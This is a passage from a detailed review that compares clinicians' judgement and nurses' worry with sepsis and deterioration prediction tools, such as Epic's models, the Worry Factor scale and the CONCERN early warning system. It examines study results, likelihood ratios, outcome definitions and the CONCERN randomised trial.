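Doctors can rank patients well enough to have a high AUROC and still use numbers that are far too high. Pandey, Knack and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same encounters in *Factors and outcomes associated with under- and overdiagnosis of sepsis* and also reported a cut-off of 10, with 96% sensitivity and 52% specificity. Together, the two cut-offs allow a rough check of what the marks meant.

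| Doctor's mark at 15 minutes | Patients | Had sepsis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 560 | 227 | 41% |
| 10 to 49 | about 760 | about 37 | 5% |
| Under 10 | about 1,160 | about 11 | 1% |

When doctors thought sepsis more likely than not, they were right 41% of the time. In the middle band, which includes a mark of 30, about one patient in 20 had sepsis. (A mark of 45 presumably meant more than a mark of 12, but the published figures don't allow a finer split.)

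This is a problem for the worked example in the first section. If a clinician's "30%" corresponds to an actual risk of 5%, the absence of an alert, with a likelihood ratio of 0.44, lowers the estimated risk to about 2%, below the example's 5% threshold for a bedside review.

That conclusion may be too strong. The doctors marked a line from "highly unlikely" to "very likely", so some may have been recording how strongly they suspected sepsis rather than its probability. Pandey and colleagues also cite an earlier paper which found that most emergency patients who meet the criteria for sepsis don't receive that diagnosis at discharge, so the true shares may be higher than those in the table. A hospital could check how accurate its own staff's estimates are by recording them and comparing them with what happened.

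When doctors strongly suspected sepsis, giving a mark of 50 or more, the patient had a 41% chance of having it. The absence of an alert, with a likelihood ratio of 0.44, would lower that only to 23%, assuming that the doctor and the system make unrelated mistakes.

### A diagnosis that doctors help to write

The study's outcome was a discharge billing code for sepsis, marked as present on arrival. An emergency doctor who suspects sepsis writes it in the notes, orders cultures and starts antibiotics. The ward team reads those notes, as does a coder weeks later, so the doctor's suspicion can influence the code. If another patient has an equally severe infection but nobody writes "sepsis", the coder may record pneumonia, and the doctor's low rating then counts as correct. Both effects make the doctors look more accurate than they were. Critics of Epic's first sepsis model objected to billing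 codes as an outcome, and it would be inconsistent to accept them here without similarly discounting the results.

Pandey and colleagues also measured the doctors' accuracy against a second outcome, which combined codes for infection with codes for organ failure and did not require a sepsis diagnosis. The doctors' accuracy was modestly lower on this outcome. It depends less on the doctors' own judgement, although the infection codes still come from records that the same doctors began.

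Morgenstern, an emergency physician, suspects that the doctors did better than the figures show, because some of the "missed" patients may have caught an infection later in their stay. "Missed" also seems the wrong word for the ten patients in the study's table of sepsis cases with low ratings, since all of them received antibiotics in the emergency department. But Morgenstern admits to a long-standing dislike of decision tools and tells readers to allow for it.

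A Swiss study dealt with the problem more directly by hiding the doctors' impressions from the specialists who helped decide the diagnoses. Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, followed 444 patients in Basel who had abnormal vital signs and symptoms of infection. Before any blood results or scans were available, the attending physician rated the probability of a bacterial infection from 0 to 10. In 201 cases, a positive laboratory test for a microbe matched the clinical diagnosis and settled it. The panel of specialists decided the rest.

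| Predictor of bacterial infection | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Doctors' impression | 0.87 |
| C-reactive protein (blood test) | 0.76 |
| White cell count | 0.73 |
| Procalcitonin (blood test) | 0.67 |
| NEWS | 0.65 |

The panel still read patient reports and follow-up letters, which doctors' suspicions could have shaped. NEWS was also a weak comparison, since it wasn't designed to tell bacterial from viral infections. But the doctors, before seeing any results, clearly outperformed two blood tests that hospitals use for this purpose. Doctors' success in Minneapolis is therefore unlikely to be due only to the choice of outcome.

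The SGEM (2024), an emergency medicine podcast, cites a review of studies of decision aids published in one journal from 1998 to 2015. Only 11% of the studies compared the aid with doctors' judgement. Among those, doctors did better in 29%, the aid did better in 10%, and the results were equal or mixed in 46%.

Doctors who outperform the LASSO model might not outperform Epic's second model, which was tuned on far more data. The researchers trained the LASSO model on 80% of their own data, or about 2,000 patients, whereas Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 visits to tune Epic's. Nobody has reported running Epic's model on these patients, and at 15 minutes there would often have been little data to put into it. Only about 7% of the patients with sepsis had a white cell count by then, and Epic recommends discarding first-hour scores until a blood count is available, so a doctor's judgement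 may be the only usable prediction in the first 15 minutes.

Being asked about sepsis may also have helped the doctors. Morgenstern describes a doctor who leaves the room thinking that a patient has a blood clot in the lungs, is asked about sepsis by a researcher, and realises that it belongs on the list of possible diagnoses. Nobody asks that question on an ordinary shift. The study therefore measured doctors' sensitivity after a prompt that served roughly the same purpose as an alert.

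### Predicting death from a record

In a Dutch study, a machine learning model was better than doctors at predicting which patients with sepsis would die. Van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, used the records of 1,344 patients who came to the emergency department in Maastricht with sepsis, 174 of whom died within 31 days. They trained a boosted-tree model on 1,244 of the patients and tested it on the other 100. Two consultants and two residents in internal medicine read simulated records of the same 100 patients and predicted who would die.

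| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 92% | 78% | 0.85 |
| SOFA | 77% | 74% | 0.75 |
| Doctors (average of four) | 72% | 74% | 0.74 |

Only 13 of the 100 patients died, so the model identified 12 of them and the average doctor identified between nine and ten. An exact 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 13 runs from 64% to almost 100%. The paper gives 87% to 95%, but an interval that narrow would require well over 100 deaths. The model may well be better than these four doctors, but how much better is very uncertain.

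The gap between the Dutch doctors' AUROC of 0.74 and the Minneapolis doctors' 0.90 is also partly due to how the AUROCs were calculated. Each AUROC in the Dutch table is almost exactly the average of the sensitivity and the specificity, which is what the calculation gives for yes-or-no predictions. If the Minneapolis doctors' scores were also converted to yes-or-no predictions, with a cut-off of 50, their AUROC would be about 0.84.

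Three differences remain between the Dutch and Minneapolis studies. The Dutch doctors never saw the patients, which van Doorn and colleagues accept may have led them to underestimate what doctors can do. The doctors couldn't observe skin colour, effort of breathing or the way someone answers a question, so the study tested how well people weigh up a page of numbers. They also had much more data than the Minneapolis doctors, with up to two hours of blood results, and a model can learn from more than a thousand past patients how to combine them. Finally, the Dutch study used a different outcome, death within a month, which depends on age, other illnesses and whatever happens after the emergency department, and an emergency doctor often never learns who died.

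The Basel study suggests that how doctors compare with sepsis tools depends heavily on the outcome being predicted, because the same doctors judged both bacterial infection and death within 30 days after the same first look at each patient. They were much better than NEWS at predicting bacterial infection but about equal to it at predicting death, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83 after adjustment for age and sex. The question about death allowed only a yes or a no, which may have lowered their AUROC. But they identified only 16 of 28 deaths (57%), and the likelihood ratio for a "no" was 0.51, little better than that for no alert from a typical warning system. They also overestimated risk again, judging that 82 patients were more likely than not to die, when 16 of them did.

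The Maastricht group later tested a successor to its model in a randomised trial, in which doctors changed the treatment plan for one patient in 644. This time the doctors saw the patients in person. They answered questions such as whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days, and rated their concern from 1 to 10, according to *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*. ReachMD reports that the model's AUROC of 0.84 was "at least as high as" that of these intuition questions. This is a much weaker claim than the 2021 paper made, which suggests that seeing the patient narrowed the gap between the doctors and the model.

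A larger comparison from 2025 tested predictions of hospital admission, an easier outcome to predict. At six emergency departments in New York, triage nurses and a model both predicted which of 46,912 visits would end in admission. The model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). The model had learned from 1.8 million earlier visits. Staff decide on admission in fairly regular ways, which suits a model trained on past decisions, but admission is a weak indicator of whether a particular patient is about to get worse.

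### When the model is silent by design

In all of these comparisons, a low score for a patient with sepsis counts as an error, even though the model may be doing what its developers trained it to do.

Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues surveyed 153 clinicians at three American medical centres for *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025). The clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the onset time assigned by the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

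The gap follows from the definition of sepsis, which requires organ function to have worsened measurably. A rising creatinine level, for example, appears in the record only after the kidneys have begun to fail and someone has sent a blood sample. A doctor who thinks a patient has a dangerous infection has no reason to wait for organ damage, since antibiotics are meant to prevent it.

Developers use the onset time to create labels, the correct answers a model is trained to predict. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* describes a public dataset from a 2019 competition that labels each hour of a septic patient's stay as positive from six hours before onset, and negative before that. If onset is at 6 p.m., the positive labels start at noon. The average clinician in the survey would have started antibiotics at 11 a.m., an hour still labelled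 negative. A model that had learned its labels perfectly would not flag the patient at 11 a.m., and more training on the same labels would only make it more confident in that prediction.

A validation study would not detect the problem. The noon alert comes six hours before the official onset of sepsis, so the study counts it as an early success. The sensitivity figure does not reflect the hour when a doctor wanted to treat and the screen showed nothing. Early treatment may widen the gap between doctors' judgement and the tool's alerts. If antibiotics work before the patient's organs fail, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and every hour of the stay then becomes an example of when not to alert.

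The survey does not show that the clinicians were right to treat so early. All eight cases were sepsis, so we can't tell how often the same clinicians would have treated patients who didn't have it. They also had only a summary to read, whereas ward staff have other patients to look after. In the four-site study of Epic's second model, the software typically flagged the cases it caught more than an hour before staff placed their own orders, so clinicians in practice are often slower than those in the survey.

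Seven hours also matter less for some patients than for others. The SGEM cites a randomised trial in which ambulance crews gave antibiotics to some patients with suspected sepsis. Those patients got antibiotics 96 minutes earlier than the others, and 8% of each group died. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a study of 34,087 patients, found that about 40% had only possible sepsis. Very few of these patients went on to develop sepsis, and antibiotic timing made little difference to them. A doctor who suspects sepsis before the model flags it has the strongest case for acting at once when the patient may be going into shock. For a stable patient with a possible infection, there may be time for another examination and a blood test first.

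A low score from a model trained on Sepsis-3 onset means only that the patient is predicted not to meet the formal criteria within the next few hours. The doctor has to make a broader judgement, because a patient with a low score may still have an infection that needs treatment now.

### Whose impression, and of which patient

The best evidence supports an experienced doctor's strong suspicion, formed at the bedside of a visibly ill patient. In Minneapolis, a doctor's suspicion score of 50 or more multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 5.5. If a warning system with a negative likelihood ratio of 0.44 then gave no alert, the odds would still be 2.4 times as high as before anyone had examined the patient.

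The doctors were most often wrong about sepsis in older patients and those with low blood pressure, low oxygen or an abnormal temperature. They missed few cases in these groups but suspected sepsis in too many patients who had something else. All of these patients were critically ill, so doctors who wrongly suspected sepsis were usually still right that the patient was in danger. Their errors are a reason to consider other diagnoses, but not to treat such patients less urgently.

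A doctor's lack of suspicion deserves more caution, because the patients with sepsis whom doctors miss can have near-normal vital signs. The 48 whom the doctors missed at 15 minutes had a median temperature of 36.9 °C and a median systolic pressure of 130 mmHg, compared with 37.7 °C and 115 mmHg for those they caught. A score based on vital signs would tend to be low for the same patients, so a low score adds little evidence against sepsis when the doctor doesn't suspect it either.

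Blood results often changed the doctors' minds. By 60 minutes they suspected sepsis in 25 of the 48 patients they had first missed. The median white cell count was 18.9, well above normal, in those 25 patients and 13.0 in the 23 still missed. The doctors had apparently also stopped suspecting sepsis in about 18 patients who had it, since the sensitivity of 85.1% at 60 minutes implies about 41 misses in total, unless some patients had no second mark.

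The early misses did limited harm. The missed patients got antibiotics after a median of 48 minutes, only ten minutes later than the others, and Pandey and colleagues found no link between an early miss and death after adjusting for severity. Doctors tend to miss patients who are less ill. *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis* cites a study in which 2.3% of patients with unrecognised sepsis died in hospital, compared with 10.4% of those with recognised sepsis. In Minneapolis there were plenty of doctors for four beds, but on a ward at night nobody may check a patient again for hours, so neither result shows that a miss there would do as little harm.

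Less experienced doctors' first impressions are probably less reliable, but there is little direct evidence. Senior doctors made 94% of the Minneapolis assessments, so that study reveals little about juniors. In Maastricht, consultants identified more of the patients who died than residents did, but the comparison included only two consultants and two residents. Espejo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which accuracy rose with experience, although they could not record their own doctors' experience.

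The value of brief contact is harder to judge. *Early Identification of Sepsis by Emergency Medical Services* found that ambulance crews had written "suspected sepsis" for only two of 12 patients who had it, and "suspected infection" for another four. The crews may have suspected sepsis more often than they recorded it, and 12 cases are very few. The doctors in Minneapolis and Basel had also spent only minutes with their patients, and they did well. A brief assessment by an experienced person who has been asked a specific question seems to be quite useful.

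None of these comparisons measured fatigue. The Basel team recruited patients only on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., so its results don't cover the hours when tiredness is most likely. Trusting an exhausted doctor's impression less is reasonable, but these studies can't be used to estimate how much less.

On a ward at night, the doctor making the decision may not have seen the patient. A doctor who hears a nurse's concern over the phone and finds the numbers in the record reassuring is in much the same position as the four doctors in Maastricht, who had only the record and missed more than a quarter of the deaths. The doctor's opinion also rests largely on data that the warning system has already scored, so it should not count as a second, independent reason to overrule the person at the bedside.

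## Nurses' worry and the CONCERN warning system

On a ward at night, nurses spend far more time with patients than doctors do. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* that nurses can notice changes that vital signs and blood tests capture poorly. A patient may grow paler while needing a little more oxygen at each check, take longer to regain a normal blood pressure after staff turn them in bed, or seem slightly less alert.

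*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a review of research on general wards, found 37 signs that worried nurses and sorted them into ten groups. Nurses often described being worried before a patient's vital signs changed. However, all the evidence came from looking back at past cases, and a nurse who knows that a patient later collapsed may remember being more worried than they were at the time.

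These signs often reach the record late or go unread. The researchers behind CONCERN, a warning system that uses nurses' record-keeping, note in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* that nurses write their concerns as comments beside a patient's readings, but colleagues rarely view them. On a paper chart, a nurse could draw attention to a concern by circling a number in red or putting a coloured sheet at the front. Patients also notice changes. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* found that when nurses worried about surgical patients who later had complications, it was often because the patient had reported feeling worse.

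Sometimes a recorded vital sign is wrong. A pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, can show a normal value when the patient's oxygen is low. NEWS2 would then give no points for oxygen, but the nurse might still see that the patient was struggling to breathe. In *Does nurse use of a standardized flowsheet to document communication*, Gleason, Tran and colleagues (2024) investigated whether nurses' records of contacting a doctor or other senior clinician could help detect these failures. The idea is promising because a nurse's reason for calling may not depend on the faulty reading.

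Many early warning tools accept a nurse's worry as a reason to escalate when other signs are normal, but Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Nurses Worry* that what this worry means isn't always clear. To measure how well worry predicts deterioration, researchers have to record it before anyone knows the patient's outcome.

### The Worry Factor

*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of nurses on two medical and two surgical units, with 100 beds in total, at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The nurses rated their patients from 0 to 4 on a scale called the Worry Factor. A score of 0 or 1 meant that the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 meant increasing worry or certainty that the patient was.

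Nurses wrote the score on a paper form at the start of each shift, usually eight hours long, and updated it if their view changed. The scores were not part of the medical record, and the researchers did not explicitly tell doctors about them. The researchers collected 93% of the expected forms, covering 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift).

The researchers counted a score of 3 or 4 as a possible deterioration, along with any score of 2 that led the nurse to ask for a bedside visit. There were 492 of these events. Three reviewers who did not know the nurse's score judged from the records whether the patient had been deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's assessment. At least two reviewers agreed with the nurse in 380 cases (77%). The other 112 were false alarms by this standard, or about one for every three or four correct warnings.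 Epic's second sepsis model produced three to seven false alerts for every true one, although it had the harder task of predicting a specific diagnosis.

Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for the rest. The senior nurse in charge of the unit also rated some patients separately, and the two nurses agreed on whether the patient was deteriorating in 93% of 611 patient-shifts. High agreement was likely by chance, because nurses thought a patient was deteriorating in only about 6% of all shifts. Two nurses who each picked 6% of patients at random would still agree about 89% of the time.

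Worry also predicted transfers to intensive care. The likelihood ratio for a transfer in the next 24 hours was 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4 and 40.4 for a score of 4. The AUROC was 0.92 when the researchers grouped the scores into three levels. Even so, most patients whose nurses were worried were not about to go to intensive care. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the daily risk of a transfer at 0.15% for the average patient, 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a score of 4. Their own counts suggest higher risks. They recorded 76 transfers in 31,159 shifts, or about 0.7% a day, and the same likelihood ratios would then give risks of about 12% and 23%.

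The absence of an alert would not cancel out a worry score of 3 or 4. If the likelihood ratio for no alert were 0.44, the patient's odds of a transfer would still be almost eight times the average (17.8 × 0.44). The odds would be even higher if the nurse had already taken normal vital signs into account.

These results have two weaknesses. First, a nurse's worry can help cause the outcome, because nurses almost always told someone when they were worried, and a phone call can lead to a transfer that would not otherwise have happened. Second, the reviewers examined only patients who had worried a nurse, so the study did not count a miss when a patient got worse without anyone noticing and then recovered on the ward. The study therefore shows that worry is good evidence of deterioration, but not how often nurses fail to worry when they should.

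The study also recorded how other staff responded when a nurse's score rose during a shift. The nurse usually called a physician assistant, a nurse practitioner or a junior doctor.

| New score | Nurse called | Colleague came to the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 29% |
| 3 | 97% | 38% |
| 4 | 98% | 43% |

Even at the highest level of worry, fewer than half the calls led to a recorded visit. Some problems need only a new prescription, and a rapid response team may have come instead in the worst cases. But reviewers thought most of the patients in the 492 events would have benefited from a bedside assessment, so some of the calls without a recorded visit were probably missed opportunities.

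### Adding worry to a score

A nurse's worry could predict deterioration well but add little to a good score if both depend on the same vital signs. Edelson, Carey and colleagues tested this in *Data vs. Intuition* with eCART, the score that did best in the Yale comparison. When eCART rated a patient as high-risk, nurses recorded either "stable/expected" or "managing instability". The study covered 14,265 patients between 2019 and 2021.

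Of the patients whom nurses described as unstable, 12.1% deteriorated during their stay, compared with 7.0% of the others. But adding the nurses' label to eCART did not improve predictions for the next 24 hours. eCART alone had an AUROC of 0.78, the label alone 0.56, and the two together 0.75. A well-fitted model can give little or no weight to an unhelpful input, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.75 may be due more to how the researchers combined the two than to the nurses' judgement.

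The label was also a poor measure of worry. It had only two options, and a nurse might choose "stable/expected" for a very ill patient who was no worse than expected. Most importantly, nurses labelled only patients whom eCART had already flagged, so the study can't show whether a nurse's worry is useful when eCART doesn't flag a patient.

Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, found that combining clinical data with signs of nurses' concern improved predictions of deterioration. They inferred concern from how often staff recorded readings and other observations, rather than asking nurses, on the theory that a worried nurse checks a patient more often. The data came from 63,285 intensive care stays in American hospitals, 5.4% of which ended in death or included a cardiac arrest. Patients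 who deteriorated had an average of 37.5 recorded heart rates, compared with 24.7 for the others.

The researchers compared three ways of predicting deterioration 12 hours ahead: MEWS (the older points score), the number of observations in a 24-hour period alone, and the two combined.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUROC | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
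| MEWS | 24% | 95% | 12% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Number of observations | 23% | 97% | 19% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 28% | 97% | 26% | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The combined model's alerts were right about twice as often as those from MEWS. But the absence of an alert was hardly more informative, because the combined model still missed 72% of the patients who deteriorated. If a clinician put the risk at 30%, not getting an alert would lower it to about 24% with the combined model and 26% with MEWS.

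Part of the gain over MEWS may also come from better weighting of the vital signs rather than from nurses' observations. MEWS uses fixed points and a fixed threshold, whereas the researchers fitted the combined model to their own data. The comparison with the observations-only model is fairer because the researchers fitted both. Adding vital signs to that model raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.71.

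The timing of the observations probably made the models' task easier than it would be in practice. For patients who survived, the models used observations from 36 to 12 hours before discharge, when patients are usually recovering and nurses have less reason to check them. In practice, a ward nurse has to tell a deteriorating patient from one who is ill but stable. Wan and colleagues also caution that results from intensive care may not apply to ordinary wards.

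### How CONCERN works

CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), applies the same idea to whole hospitals. *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data* (Rossetti, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospital nurses enter about one item a minute into the record during a shift. Many entries are routine and vary little between patients. CONCERN looks for departures from that routine, such as extra readings, readings at unusual hours and optional comments. In CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, adds the example of a patient who gets more of the medicines that nurses give only when needed.

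The model uses the previous 24 hours of a patient's record, along with the time of day, the day of the week and how long the patient has been in hospital. According to *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the plan for the trial, software also processes the text of nurses' notes. Boosted trees, the method used in Epic's second sepsis model, then estimate the risk of deterioration over the next 24 hours. Researchers trained the trees on hospital stays from 2015 to 2019. They counted a patient as deteriorating at the first cardiac arrest, rapid response call, sepsis, transfer to intensive care or death.

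Every hour, the software updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. Double-clicking the icon shows the reasons for the rating. The software does not send a pop-up or text message, so a red icon has no effect until someone looks at the list.

In a hypothetical case, nurses on a ward take vital signs every four hours. At two in the morning, a nurse thinks a patient looks pale and takes an extra set of readings, which are normal. The nurse repeats them at three and again at half past four, and adds a comment that the patient is "not himself". The patient's NEWS2 score is still 0. CONCERN takes into account the optional comment and the three extra sets of readings at an hour when staff usually let patients sleep, so its icon may turn yellow. If it does, a doctor who logs in at six can see that something has changed,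 even if nobody has phoned.

The first Epic sepsis model also depended on what clinicians did, which was a serious flaw. CONCERN's developers use this dependence openly, to pass one person's worry on to the rest of the team. A yellow icon gives new information to a doctor who hasn't spoken to the nurse, but it should not make the nurse in the example any more certain, because it mostly reflects their own three sets of readings.

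Rossetti and colleagues report that CONCERN can predict deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other warning systems. That lead is over other software, not over nurses. CONCERN can respond to a nurse's concern only after it changes what the nurse does, so the nurse is usually concerned before the system gives a warning.

A green icon is weak evidence that a patient is stable. *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) reports that the model's sensitivity is 64% on ordinary wards and 59% in intensive care, so it misses 36% and 41% of cases respectively. Its 97% accuracy is much less informative because only about 5% of the ward cases were positive, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

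The same calculation gives a green icon on a ward a likelihood ratio of about 0.36, which would lower a 30% risk to 13%. That might be a reasonable adjustment for a doctor who knows nothing about the nurse's view, but it would be a mistake for a nurse who is already worried. The icon is largely an indirect measure of how worried the nurses are, and this nurse already knows that. If it is green, the most likely explanations are that the nurse has not yet written much down or that the model classes the pattern of entries as ordinary. A doctor can also find out more reliably whether the nurse is worried by asking.

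### The trial

The CONCERN trial ran at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States between October 2020 and October 2022, for one year at each of two health systems. Researchers randomly assigned 37 units to show the icon and 37 to usual care. They did not change the hospitals' rules for responding to deterioration. The final paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The trial included 60,893 hospital stays, and some patients had more than one. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes these as more than 60,000 patients.

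| | CONCERN | Usual care | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | – |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 35.6% lower |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 7.5% lower |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 24.9% higher |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 8.6% shorter |

NEJM Journal Watch calculates from the death rates that the system would save one life for every 250 stays. Cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days did not differ significantly. Rossetti and colleagues describe stays as 11.2% shorter, but the average lengths of stay and the ratio of 0.914 they report both give 8.6%. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* reports a 12% increase in the number of patients who left hospital alive. That can't be right if about 99% of both groups survived, and it may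 be a misreading of a result about how quickly patients went home.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the before-and-after study in New Jersey, but the size of the effect is surprising. Deaths fell by more than a third across all the patients in the analysis, about twice the reduction among flagged patients in the Kaiser and New Jersey programmes. Those programmes sent alerts to people whose job was to respond, while CONCERN only added a coloured icon. Even the low end of the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 22% to 47%, is a large reduction.

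The way the researchers counted deaths may explain some of the apparent reduction. They followed each patient only until the first bad event, so if a patient developed sepsis or had an unexpected transfer to intensive care and died a week later, the analysis counted the sepsis or the transfer but not the death. CONCERN increased these transfers. Applied to the rates under usual care, the adjusted results amount to about 3.4 fewer deaths and 3.4 more transfers per 1,000 stays. If, hypothetically, a quarter of those extra patients later died in intensive care, about a quarter of the apparent benefit would disappear. The lower rate of sepsis in the CONCERN group would have the opposite effect, because the analysis would have left out fewer later deaths in that group. Comparing all deaths in hospital, including those after sepsis or a transfer, would show how much of the reduction came from the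 counting method.

The researchers also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care-only order before any of the events in the trial. If a red icon led doctors to discuss these orders sooner, the trial would have excluded some dying patients from the CONCERN group while keeping similar patients in the usual-care group. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

By chance, the usual-care group also had more intensive care units (12 compared with nine), where deaths are more common. The researchers adjusted for time in intensive care, which is probably why the reduction in deaths is smaller after adjustment than in the raw figures. Staff knew which units had the icon, COVID-19 disrupted the trial, and all four hospitals were in urban areas of one region. Rossetti is also a named inventor on a patent application for the technology. CONCERN probably helped patients, but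 a hospital that adopts it should not count on reducing deaths by a third.

### More transfers to intensive care

The trial plan listed unexpected transfers to intensive care among the bad outcomes that CONCERN was meant to reduce. When transfers rose, Rossetti and colleagues argued that the increase was a benefit because patients reached intensive care early enough for treatment to work. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

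The extra transfers can't easily explain the whole fall in deaths. There was only about one for each death avoided, so every one would have had to save a life. If the fall is real, CONCERN must also have helped in other ways, such as earlier treatment on the ward or earlier transfers for patients who would have gone to intensive care anyway.

Rossetti offers some evidence for earlier transfers. In 54 patients who were transferred to intensive care, the CONCERN score had risen during the previous 48 hours. All of those who died were transferred at least 36 hours after the score rose, and each hour of delay was associated with 28% higher odds of death. But 54 patients are too few for a reliable estimate. If each hour had that effect, a 12-hour delay would multiply the odds of death by about 19, which is hard to believe. Doctors may also have waited longer with certain patients for reasons that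 affected their chances of survival.

The increase also adds to demand for intensive care beds. Liu, reviewing the trial for JournalFeed, admired the results but advised hospitals to add intensive care capacity before adopting a similar system. Without spare beds, transferring one patient earlier can delay another patient's transfer.

### When CONCERN would be silent

Those 54 patients came from a group of 100 who had an unexpected transfer to intensive care before any confirmed sepsis. The other 46 had no rise in their CONCERN score in the 48 hours before they moved, even though somebody was worried enough to arrange the transfer. Some of them may already have had a yellow or red icon, which would not count as a rise.

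By design, the CONCERN icon appears only after a patient has been in hospital for 24 hours, so a nurse who is worried on the first day has no score to consult. Most of the sepsis cases at the Tufts hospitals began on that first day. The trial also left out specialist wards such as oncology and psychiatry, so its results don't show how well the icon works there.

A worried nurse may also be too busy to write anything down. Suppose a nurse is concerned about one patient and has just taken an extra set of readings when a second patient's heart stops. The nurse may spend the next hour or more with the second patient, and the first patient's record will contain nothing unusual. Rossetti, Lee and colleagues use a similar example to warn developers that patients may have received care that was not recorded. Gleason also says that staff may delay entering vital signs as a shift gets busier, and that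 this can happen when patients are sicker. These accounts come from people who know the work, but they don't measure how often CONCERN misses a patient for this reason.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals relaxed their rules on what nurses had to record. Rossetti reports that nurses with heavy workloads kept recording essential information, such as vital signs and checks on breathing, and cut back on routine entries, such as whether the patient was wearing an identity band. This suggests that CONCERN would not lose its most useful data whenever a ward is busy. But the finding doesn't cover how promptly nurses recorded the information, and a late entry could still delay a warning.

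Charting habits differ between hospitals and between nurses on the same ward. In some hospitals nurses record only abnormal findings, while in others they must also confirm each normal one. Rossetti, Lee and colleagues add that hospitals can change their record systems from month to month. These differences are well known, and they would probably keep CONCERN from giving a warning if a hospital used a model trained elsewhere, though this is an inference. For example, three extra sets of readings overnight would stand out much less on a ward where policy requires readings every hour than on one where nurses take them every four hours.

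Testing in more places can reduce this risk. Researchers had tested models of this kind in only four hospitals before Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025) tried them on records from many hospitals across the United States, in *Conceptual framework for prediction models of patient deterioration based on nursing documentation*. The same team reported in a 2026 paper that the models performed well. That supports the general approach, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular hospital's copy suits its wards.

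Nurses may also write less about some patients than others. Rossetti reports that, after adjustment, nurses entered fewer comments for patients whose main language was not English, although the number of vital signs did not differ significantly. A nurse who can't easily talk with a patient may learn less to write down, such as a new pain or a feeling that something is wrong. If comments help turn the icon yellow, warnings for these patients might come later. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the difference in the average number of comments was small. Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page describes a project to bring the system to seven more hospitals and check for biases of this kind.

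The most worrying possibility is that nurses check patients less because they trust the icon. CONCERN depends on the extra checks that nurses choose to make. If a nurse skips one because the icon is green, the record contains less evidence of concern and the icon is more likely to stay green. The next nurse, seeing that the icon has been green all night, then has even less reason to make extra checks. With NEWS2, a nurse who is reassured by a low total will still take the next scheduled readings, and those can raise it.

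This feedback is an inference, and the trial's results show no sign that it did serious harm within a year. Rossetti and colleagues do not report whether nurses checked patients with green icons less often. Nogueira and Gleason argue in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise* that predictive software can undermine nurses' confidence, but the article is an opinion piece. A hospital could test for this feedback by comparing how many optional readings nurses take for similar patients before and after it introduces the icon.

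Once nurses know how the system works, they may also do the opposite and record extra readings so that a doctor will take notice. Gleason thinks this could be good because it gives nurses another way to show they are worried. But if the habit spread, a pattern that once meant serious concern would become ordinary, and developers would have to retrain the model.

New technology could weaken the signal even if nurses behave as before. Rossetti expects AI to change how nurses chart, for example through software that listens at the bedside and fills in the record. Some hospitals connect monitors directly to their records. If a machine enters the heart rate every five minutes, the number of readings no longer depends on a nurse's decision to check. The record would then show less of what the nurse thinks, even though it would contain more data about the patient. In that case, a hospital might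 do better to ask nurses to rate their worry from 0 to 4, as the Mayo Clinic did.

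## An experiment on clinicians when the AI gives no answer

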